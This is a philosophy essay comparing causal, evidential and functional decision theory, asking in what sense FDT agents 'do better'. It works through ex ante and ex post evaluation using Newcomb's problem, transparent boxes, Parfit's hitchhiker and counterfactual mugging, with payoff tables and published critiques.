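# Ex Ante and Ex Post Evaluation: In What Sense Do Functional Decision Theorists Do Better?

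## What does it mean for one decision theory to do better than another?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is not certain what her choice will lead to. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over two versions, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which agree about nearly every everyday choice but disagree about a small family of strange ones. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third version, functional decision theory (FDT), and argued for it largely on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more utility than agents who follow either of the others. Whether they do depends on what we compare, and on whether we compare it before or after the agent has learned something about her situation.

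### Acts, observations and policies

All three theories compare options by their expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. There are two possible states of the world, rain (probability 0.6) and no rain (0.4), which she can't control. Her options are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. Each combination of option and state has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she prefers it. Staying dry but having to carry an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with her hands free has 10. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if she chooses the option. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since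 the outcome is the same whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

So far the walker has observed nothing before choosing. Suppose she now hears a forecast first, and that it is right nine times in ten whether or not it rains. An act is what an agent does on one occasion, given what she has observed, while a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible forecasts and two options, the walker has four policies. She can score them before she turns on the radio by using her prior, the probabilities she holds before the observation in question. Her prior probability of rain is 0.6, so her prior probability of a rain forecast is 0.58.

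| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, leave it if the forecast is dry | 6.5 |
| Take it whatever the forecast | 5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 4 |
| Leave it if the forecast is rain, take it if the forecast is dry | 2.5 |

The 6.5 is 0.58 × 5, for the times she hears "rain" and carries the umbrella, plus 0.36 × 10, for the times she hears "dry" and the forecast is correct.

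She could also skip the table, wait for the forecast and then compare acts. If she hears "rain", the probability of rain rises to about 0.93, and taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, against about 0.7 for leaving it. If she hears "dry", the probability of rain falls to one in seven, and leaving the umbrella is better, at about 8.6 to 5. These are the acts in her best policy. Whatever the numbers, ranking policies beforehand and ranking acts afterwards agree as long as her choice of policy doesn't affect how likely she is to hear each forecast. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one part for each observation, so improving one part then improves the whole. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) contain a proof of the corresponding result for games in which each player has private information: no player can gain by changing her strategy before she learns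 that information if and only if no player can gain by changing it afterwards.

### Newcomb's problem

The strange cases involve a predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the payoffs accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of them, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million into box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone away. By convention the dollars stand for units of utility, so a second million is worth as much as the first.

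EDT, CDT and FDT all require the agent to maximise expected utility. They differ in what they suppose when calculating how probable an outcome is *if* the agent does a certain thing.

Under EDT, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she has observed. She works out what to expect from each act using ordinary conditional probabilities. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she should expect that it almost certainly contains a million dollars, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she had taken both boxes would be worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the figures for a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of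 the time, which are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

An agent who follows CDT chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing she does now can change whether box B is full, so she should use the same probability p that it is full when evaluating each option. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. She knows that a good predictor will have foreseen this and that she will probably get only $1,000, but she attributes that to the situation she was given rather than to a mistake in her choice.

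FDT starts from a different idea of what an agent chooses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes its followers as asking which output of their decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome. The decision function is the rule that turns the agent's beliefs and goals into a choice, and the agent should pick the output that would be best wherever that output makes a difference. In Newcomb's problem, it makes a difference to both the agent's action and the predictor's model of her. When she supposes that her function outputs "take both", she must also suppose that the predictor's model gave the same output, and so that box B is probably empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the functional decision theorist takes one.

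This reasoning relies on a relation called "subjunctive dependence", which holds between two processes that depend on the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and repainting one would not change the other.

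FDT and EDT also differ here, although both lead to one-boxing. In the imaginary smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the textbook account, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, as does a follower of CDT, since the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and does not depend on the output of that reasoning.

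FDT has a problem that its rivals do not share. The agent has to weigh her options by supposing that a mathematical function gives an output that may be mathematically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem arises only for an agent who is certain which function she is running, and few human beings are.

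### Transparent boxes

In the original problem, the agent learns nothing between forming her prior and making her choice, so a policy amounts to a single act. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before she chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 into box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*.

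The problem is unclear without that last condition. An agent who can see into box B can choose differently depending on whether it is full or empty, so she has four policies, like the walker with her forecast. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, leaves the condition out and has the predictor forecast only whether a participant one-boxes. If she would take one box when B is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true. The condition removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what each agent would do if she saw the million.

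Suppose the agent looks, and both boxes are full. A follower of CDT takes both, for the same reason as before. A follower of EDT now takes both as well. She can see the million, so taking the extra $1,000 is no longer evidence that box B is empty, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT takes only box B. She reasons that if the procedure she runs on seeing a full box were to output "take both", the predictor would very probably have foreseen it, and she would be looking at an empty box instead. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, attributes the same three choices to the three theories and finds FDT's choice highly counterintuitive, since the agent leaves behind $1,000 she can see.

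An evidential decision theorist who would leave the $1,000 behind when she can't see into box B will take it once she can, even though the prizes and the predictor's accuracy haven't changed. She can foresee that she will do this, and that the predictor will have foreseen it too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. This problem didn't arise in the umbrella case, because the walker's plans had no effect on which forecast she would hear, whereas here what the agent would do on seeing a full box helps determine whether she ever sees one.

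### Where to stand

One can assess a choice from three standpoints, but economists and philosophers do not always use the terms for them in the same way.

| Standpoint | Economists' term | Term in what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | ex ante | ex ante |
| After the observation, before the outcome | interim | ex post |
| After the outcome, with all uncertainty gone | ex post | none |

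The economists' terms, as Brown University's notes define them, come from games in which each player learns something private before she moves. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people's welfare is measured and in whether their incentives are taken into account.

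An assessment made after the outcome is known mostly measures luck. If the walker hears "rain", takes her umbrella and gets a fine afternoon, she scores 5 where she could have had 10, but nobody concludes that she chose badly. The dispute over FDT is about the two earlier standpoints. Ex ante evaluation ranks policies by their expected utility under the prior, before any observation. Ex post evaluation, as the term is used from here on, ranks acts by their expected utility after the observation. This looser sense of "ex post" matters little in transparent Newcomb, because an agent who has seen into both boxes is uncertain only about what she will do.

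The two evaluations differ in what they rank as well as in the probabilities they use. Cooper and colleagues express the ex ante standpoint as the question of what the agent would have wanted to commit herself to at some earlier, perhaps merely hypothetical, time before she faced the problem. The answer depends on how much earlier that time is. They note that if the predictor had worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any later date would still plan to take both boxes.

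### The best act and the better-off agent

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents do better, they are measuring "utility achieved", which is how much utility one would expect an agent to get, on average, if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. Schwarz objects that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Someone who sees that box B is full gets $1,000 more by following CDT than by following FDT. Schwarz grants that FDT agents also do better in a sense, because they tend to find themselves in different situations from CDT agents, and a predictor who knows how they choose will usually have left them the million. He suggests that this sense matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime.

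So "does better" can answer either of two questions: which act is best for this agent in front of these boxes, or which kind of agent gets more. In ordinary life we can safely treat these as the same question, since the walker who chooses best on each forecast also does best over the year.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight readings of the claim that one decision theory is better than another, and when a predictor is involved, which theory wins depends on the reading. On one reading, we imagine a small miracle that overrides the agent's make-up at the moment of choice and changes nothing else. The prediction then no longer has to match what she does, so two-boxing does better in Newcomb's problem. On another, we compare the money received by agents who actually take one box with the money received by those who actually take two, and the one-boxers do better. The essay concludes that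 there is probably no fact about which theory is best until somebody says what the theory is for.

That conclusion is stronger than the ambiguity alone supports, because one of the two senses may still be the one that matters for rational choice. Both parties to this dispute believe that one of them is, but they disagree about which. Choosing the second question does not by itself determine which theory does better, either. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that for almost any pair of theories there are cases where one does better than the other on average, so the result depends heavily on which cases are included.

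Two of Yudkowsky and Soares's agents illustrate the disagreement. Fiona, who follows FDT, sees that box B is full, leaves the $1,000 and goes home with $1 million. Carl, who follows CDT, sees that box B is empty, takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000. Everyone agrees that Fiona ends up richer, but they disagree about whether that gives her any reason to leave the $1,000 when the million is already in front of her.

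## How can a choice be best before an observation and worse after it?

Fiona's policy in the transparent Newcomb problem is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Carl's is to take both boxes whatever he sees. Before either of them has looked, Fiona's policy has a far higher expected utility than Carl's. It is equally true that after they have looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether B is full or empty.

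### Transparent Newcomb in numbers

Suppose the predictor forecasts only what an agent would do on seeing that box B is full, and is right 99 per cent of the time. Box B will then be full with probability 0.99 if her policy is to leave the $1,000 when she sees it full, and with probability 0.01 if her policy is to take both boxes. What she would do on seeing it empty doesn't affect these probabilities.

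| If B is full | If B is empty | Probability that B is full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

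Fiona's policy, in the first row, has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Carl's, in the third row, has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same two totals to show what followers of CDT and EDT would gain by irrevocably committing in advance to leave the $1,000 behind if the box is full. Their expected payoff would rise from $11,000 to $990,010, so they would bind themselves in this way if they could.

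Carl never gets less than Fiona on the same observation. He gets $1,000 more if box B is full and the same amount if it is empty. But Fiona's expected payoff before the observation is $979,010 higher than his. Her policy raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99, which is worth $980,000 because a full box contains $1 million. She also leaves $1,000 behind 99 per cent of the time, which lowers her expected payoff by $990.

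The same pattern can appear when we compare hospitals. One hospital may have a better survival rate than another for both mild and severe cases, but a worse rate overall because many more of its cases are severe. We wouldn't blame it for its overall rate, since it didn't choose how ill its patients were. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, the agent's policy helps determine which box she sees. Fiona and Carl disagree about whether that influence should still count once she has seen the box.

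Fiona's policy can be better before the observation even if the predictor is far less than 99 per cent accurate. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, Fiona's policy is worth $1,000,000*a* + $1,000(1 − *a*) and Carl's is worth $1,001,000(1 − *a*) + $1,000*a*. These are equal when *a* is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03 per cent. Below that accuracy, Carl's policy is better even before anybody looks. The threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05 per cent in the original problem because Fiona can see when box B is empty and then take the $1,000.

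### When the two standpoints agree

We can write the expected utility of any policy as a sum with one term for each observation. If π is a policy and *o* is an observation, then

V(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*, π),

where the sum runs over all the observations the agent might make. P(*o* | π) is the prior probability that she will observe *o* if π is her policy, and U(*o*, π) is her expected utility once she has observed it. In transparent Newcomb there are two terms, one for the full box and one for the empty one.

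Now make two assumptions. The first is that the probability of each observation is the same whatever the agent's policy. The second is that her expected utility after an observation depends only on what she does there, and not on what she would have done had she observed something else. The sum then becomes

V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × U(*o*, π(*o*)),

where π(*o*) is the act that the policy assigns to *o*. Each act now appears in exactly one term. If the agent changes what she would do at one observation, every other term stays as it was, so she gets the best total by choosing the best act at each observation separately. That is also what she would do if she waited for the observation and then compared acts. (An observation with a prior probability of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the ex ante ranking is indifferent to what she does there.)

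The walker with the umbrella meets both assumptions. The "rain" forecast contributes 2.9 to her total if she would take the umbrella on hearing it and 0.4 if she would leave it. The "dry" forecast contributes 3.6 if she would leave it and 2.1 if she would take it. Adding one number from each pair gives the values of her four policies, which are 6.5, 5, 4 and 2.5. Taking the umbrella on a rainy forecast adds 2.5 compared with leaving it, whatever she plans to do on a dry one.

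*deriving conditional expected utility from pareto efficient*, a post on the forum LessWrong that restates an argument by John Wentworth, applies the same algebra to somebody choosing a restaurant from its reviews. She draws up a table with one row for each set of reviews she might read, and fills in each row to maximise her overall expected utility. When she fills in one row, she can ignore every world in which she would have read different reviews, because her entry in that row has no effect there. She is then maximising her expected utility conditional on the reviews, multiplied by the probability of reading them. Since that probability is constant, she maximises conditional expected utility without setting out to update her beliefs.

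Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if she still wants to carry out her best plan when the time comes. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) say that an agent who maximises expected utility is automatically dynamically consistent if she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. An expected utility maximiser also has to update by Bayes' rule to be dynamically consistent, and they regard this as the main justification for the rule.

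A functional decision theorist can use that justification. If the reason to condition on an observation is that doing so carries out the best plan, that reason no longer applies when conditioning defeats the best plan. But the causal decision theorist has another reason to condition, because she can see the money. She thinks her beliefs should fit her evidence whether or not that helps her follow a plan.

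Economists have also studied agents for whom the terms don't separate even without a predictor. Hanany and Klibanoff use a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they know the odds of the bets they prefer. Suppose they learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between black and red. If it isn't, both pairs of bets leave them with the same choice and the same prizes, but they planned to choose black in the first pair and red in the second. Anyone who considers only what can still happen must abandon one of these plans.

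These people are not maximising expected utility. Wakker (1997) explains in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* that an expected-utility maximiser can normally ignore events that didn't happen and still keep to her earlier plans, because each event contributes separately to her expected utility. Fiona and Carl, however, both maximise expected utility, and the connection between one observation and another comes from the predictor rather than from their preferences.

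### When the policy affects what the agent observes

Transparent Newcomb violates the first assumption but satisfies the second. Once the agent has seen a full box, she gets $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, depending only on what she does next. But the probability that she sees a full box is 0.99 under some policies and 0.01 under others. Changing her act in the "full" term therefore also changes the weight on the "empty" term, so she can no longer find the best policy by improving one term at a time.

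The two standpoints conflict only when the box is full. What the agent would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the prediction, so that choice can still be evaluated separately. Taking the $1,000 in that case raises the value of Fiona's policy by $10, because the probability that she will see an empty box is 0.01. Fiona and Carl would both take the $1,000.

Having the predictor forecast the agent's response to a full box also avoids a contradiction. If the predictor forecast only whether the agent would take one box, an agent who takes both boxes when B is full and one when it is empty would prove every forecast wrong. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she fills B and the agent takes both. If she forecasts two-boxing, she leaves B empty and the agent takes one. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a circular dependence, in which the contents of B depend on the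 act and the act depends on the contents. Basing the prediction on the agent's policy removes the circularity, because the policy doesn't depend on what the agent sees. This explains how a predictor can be accurate even when the boxes are transparent, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do after seeing the million.

Transparent Newcomb breaks an assumption that is common outside philosophy. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually assume that the environment is fixed independently of the program's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb-like problems as a challenge to that assumption.

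Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure in a more natural setting. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

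Suppose the agent knows what she would do in the city, so that the driver is in effect predicting it. If she would pay, she gets a lift and loses $1,000 with probability 0.99, and is left to die with probability 0.01, for an expected loss of $10,990. If she wouldn't pay, she is left to die with probability 0.99, for an expected loss of $990,000. Once she has reached the city, however, paying just costs her $1,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would both keep the money, so the driver would usually leave them behind.

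Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to transparent Newcomb, and the expected payoffs support this. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option is best. If we add $1,001,000, the hitchhiker who would pay has an expected $990,010 and the one who wouldn't has $11,000.

Even so, some philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the transparent boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be due to framing, since one story draws attention to a box of money and the other to a death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying somebody who saved your life. The causal decision theorist has a good reply, which is that the moral reasons are real reasons. An agent who cares about keeping her word gets something for her $1,000 that the calculation leaves out. To test the theories, we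 have to suppose that she cares only about her life and her money, and it is then less obvious that she should pay.

### When an act affects the payoff after a different observation

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduced a problem in which the second assumption fails. Omega, a predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and must then decide whether to pay.

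Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands either way. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

Nesov rules out most of the ordinary reasons to pay. The deal is unique and the agent will never meet Omega again, so she can't be building a reputation. He also asks the reader to assume that the coin would have landed tails in nearly all the parallel worlds of one interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she isn't sending money to luckier copies of herself. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay, but she learns of it too late for a contract to help.

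Here the agent's policy doesn't affect what she observes, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever she would do. It does affect her payoffs, because what she gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails. A policy of paying loses her $100 on tails and gains her $10,000 on heads. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with the same probability *a* whether or not the agent would pay, then paying is the better policy whenever *a* is above 50.5 per cent.

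| Problem | Does the policy affect which observation occurs? | Does an act at one observation affect the payoff at another? |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and forecast | No | No |
| Transparent Newcomb | Yes | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | Yes |

Dynamic consistency, at least as Hanany and Klibanoff define it, doesn't require the agent to pay. Their definition compares her plan only with alternatives that would have had the same results if the observation had gone the other way. Paying and refusing have different results on heads, so it doesn't compare them. An agent can therefore be dynamically consistent in this sense and still refuse to pay, even though she would have planned to pay before the toss.

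According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, unlike followers of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent pays because she follows the policy that is best by her prior, whatever she has since observed.

One reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday version. A lottery company comes to your street with its last two $100 tickets, one of which is worth $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Many people would pay him, and the purchase was a good one when he made it. But as other readers pointed out, you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and the story doesn't include the condition that he would have kept the winnings if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him. Without it, what you would do about a losing ticket has no effect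 on what you get from a winning one. You can again evaluate the two outcomes separately, and if you do repay Bob, it must be out of fairness or friendship.

Another reader imagined a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise meets Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. An agent facing Omega knows that she hasn't met No-mega, but if she evaluates policies by a prior that includes both, she may still have to refuse because of No-mega. Ex ante evaluation therefore doesn't inherently favour paying, and its result can depend on possibilities that the agent has already ruled out.

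Paying Omega is harder to defend than leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, Fiona can at least say that the million in front of her is probably there because of how she chooses. After paying Omega on tails, she is $100 poorer than Carl and can say only that she would have been $10,000 richer than him if the coin had landed heads.

In both kinds of problem, something outside the agent responds to her whole policy. Cooper and colleagues call these things "dependants" and represent each one by a function from the agent's policy to the dependant's policy. The predictor in transparent Newcomb acts before the agent looks and so determines what she sees, while Omega acts after the coin has landed and determines what she is paid. Separation can also fail without a predictor if the agent is forgetful, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

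### How FDT treats an observation

A follower of CDT or EDT who sees a full box conditions on it, giving zero probability to every possibility in which the box is empty, and compares her options using those that remain. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of FDT, by contrast, the agent's decision function has a separate output for each thing she might observe. When she sees a full box, she learns which output she is now computing. She then considers what would follow from each value that output could take, using probabilities that she hasn't conditioned on the box being full.

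Fiona sees a full box. Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that B was empty.

1. She supposes that her output for a full box is "take only B". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and box B is empty. Her output for an empty box then controls what she does, which is worth $1,000*q* on average. The total is $990,000 + $10*q*.
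2. She supposes that her output for a full box is "take both". With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and she gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 box B is empty and she gets $1,000*q* on average. The total is $10,010 + $990*q*.
3. The first total is larger for every possible value of *q*, so she takes only box B.

If she is certain that she would take both boxes after seeing an empty one, *q* is 1 and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, as in the table of policies.

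In the second step, Fiona sees a full box but evaluates an option by supposing that the box is 99 per cent likely to be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence and say that an agent should consider that she might have observed something different if her action were different. They deny that Fiona is ignoring her evidence, because she would have acted differently if the box had been empty. She would then have considered different outputs for an empty box, found that they made no difference to the prediction, and taken the $1,000.

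That answers the charge that Fiona doesn't respond to what she sees, but a critic can still object that she uses her observation only to decide which question to ask, not to answer it. In the umbrella case this is harmless. If the walker varies her output for a "rain" forecast without conditioning on having heard it, the "dry" part of the sum is the same under both options and cancels out, so she takes the umbrella, as she would if she conditioned. In transparent Newcomb, the part of the sum for the observation she didn't make doesn't cancel, and it determines her choice. The same is true of Bomb, a harsher case that critics of FDT often use, in which the agent stands to lose her life instead of $1,000.

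The same procedure leads Fiona to pay in counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails, she compares her possible outputs for tails while still giving heads a probability of one half. Omega's prediction depends on the same output, so the expected value is $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing.

The procedure varies one output at a time, so it may not find the best policy. For example, a predictor might give an agent $1,000 if she would choose A after both heads and tails, while choosing B always earns her $1. If she expects to choose B after tails, switching to A after heads gains her nothing and loses her the $1. The same reasoning applies after tails, so she may settle on B in both cases, even though choosing A in both would earn her far more. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which would solve this problem. They say that,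 as far as they can tell, the two formulations differ only in dilemmas with several agents, but this example suggests that they can also differ with one agent and a predictor.

Fiona would still take the $1,000 if she chose a whole policy after conditioning on the box being full, because every policy of taking both boxes on seeing a full one would then be worth $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act only if she chooses a policy and evaluates it without conditioning on her observation. They call this combination "updatelessness".

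MacDermott and colleagues also show that updatelessness is separate from FDT's other distinctive feature, that its followers reason about the effects of their decision function as well as their physical acts. They use a second problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent and an exact copy of her each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither observes anything relevant before choosing. They work out what six theories recommend, three that condition on observations and three that don't.

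| Theory | Conditions on the observation? | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Yes | Take both | Defect |
| FDT with conditioning | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | No | Take only B | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | No | Take only B | Defect |
| FDT | No | Take only B | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, the three theories that condition on the observation all recommend taking both boxes, and the three that do not condition on it all recommend leaving the $1,000. An agent could therefore reach the ex ante answer without accepting what FDT's defenders say about mathematical functions and their outputs. For example, she could be a causal decision theorist who uses her prior to choose a policy. An objection to leaving the $1,000 also applies to all the updateless theories, not just FDT.

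The result for updateless CDT depends on how MacDermott and colleagues draw the causal structure of the problem. In their model, the agent's policy causes the prediction, so changing the policy changes what the predictor does. The result would not hold for a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth, since no policy she chooses later can affect that forecast.

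## What do proponents mean by getting more utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. An agent would have bound herself to leave it if given the chance, an agent who leaves it has no use for a blindfold, and agents who leave it get more utility. They treat utility as the fundamental reason. They write that if agents needed to bind or blindfold themselves to get more utility, they would plausibly endorse those practices.

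### The argument from utility

Proponents argue that because the predictor can foresee what followers of each theory will do, followers of CDT and EDT will nearly always find box B empty, while followers of FDT will nearly always find it full and so get more utility in expectation. This comparison is ex ante because it depends on how often each kind of agent finds box B full. An agent who already sees a full box is no longer uncertain about whether it is full.

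Yudkowsky and Soares then ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter. They say followers of all three theories could agree that it would be great news that she follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. If some other theory were correct, they add, loving parents would have to hide the textbooks in case their children came to believe it and did worse. The standpoint here is earlier still, because the parent is thinking about the daughter's whole life before she has met any predictors. The parent is also ranking theories rather than policies for a single problem.

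Proponents conclude that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were not the one that produces the best outcomes. Schwarz points out that this assumes the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent. The evidence so far is all ex ante, but the conclusion also applies to choices made after the observation. A causal decision theorist can agree that FDT agents find the box full more often, and wish that her daughter were an FDT agent, without agreeing that her daughter has a reason to leave the $1,000 once she sees the million.

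The daughter example is also less neutral than it looks, because it asks what would be good news, which is EDT's standard. FDT doesn't always do best by that standard. In the smoking lesion problem, a parent would be relieved to hear that her daughter doesn't smoke, since this is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, even though abstaining protects nobody. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), says that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. One commenter objected that by the time she is born she either has the gene or doesn't, so her decision theory makes no difference to it. Both are right, since a parent would like to hear that her child follows EDT even though the gene gives her no reason to choose EDT for the child.

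The argument works better if the parent chooses. Suppose she could decide which theory her daughter will follow before the predictor examines the daughter. Even a parent who follows CDT would then pick FDT for transparent Newcomb, because her choice would cause the predictor to fill box B. But the timing of the choice still matters. MacAskill imagines that the predictors are long dead and that he knows what is in the opaque boxes, although his child does not. In that case he would want her to follow CDT. The parent has now made the observation himself, so the disagreement about acts and policies applies to his choice too.

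### What the paper measures

MacAskill complains more generally that "more utility" has no fixed meaning in the paper. He collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares measure different things.

| What they measure | Is it ex ante? |
|---|---|
| Utility over a follower's whole life | Yes, if we assess the life before it starts |
| Average utility if an agent faces the same dilemma repeatedly | Yes, if each repetition starts before the observation |
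| Utility "in expectation", with no stated time | Yes in context, since they count how often each agent sees a full box |
| Utility that a theory tends to achieve in practice | Not in itself, since it is a tally of results |
| Utility in worlds other than the actual one | Yes, since it gives weight to observations the agent did not make |

They sometimes limit the comparison to "fair" problems as well, but that restricts which problems count rather than when we assess them.

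The average over repetitions can depend heavily on a detail that the phrase "facing the dilemma repeatedly" leaves unstated. Suppose Fiona and Carl each face transparent Newcomb many times. If the predictor examines them afresh each time, she averages about $990,010 and he averages about $11,000. If every repetition instead starts with both boxes full and in plain view, she averages $1,000,000 and he averages $1,001,000.

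How much utility people get in practice from following a theory depends on which problems they face. A theory that does well against accurate predictors may gain its followers nothing where there are no such predictors. Over enough cases, the average utility they get should approach the ex ante expected utility, but only if the problems occur as often as the prior implies.

MacAskill thinks that the paper is mostly about utility over a life, and that this changes what kind of theory FDT is. He draws an analogy with chess, where checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Academic philosophers offer CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. If Yudkowsky and Soares are instead looking for the best procedure to run, and judging acts by whether they conform to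 it, then FDT isn't a direct rival to either theory. MacAskill adds that FDT wouldn't be the best procedure either, because nobody's brain could do the calculations at every moment, and he says he is glad that he doesn't run any of the three theories himself.

### Expected utility under the prior

Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, read a draft of the essay and proposed a single definition of getting more utility, namely having higher expected utility "with respect to the prior for the decision problem under consideration". This expected utility is V(π), the value listed for each policy in the transparent Newcomb table, and it is ex ante by construction.

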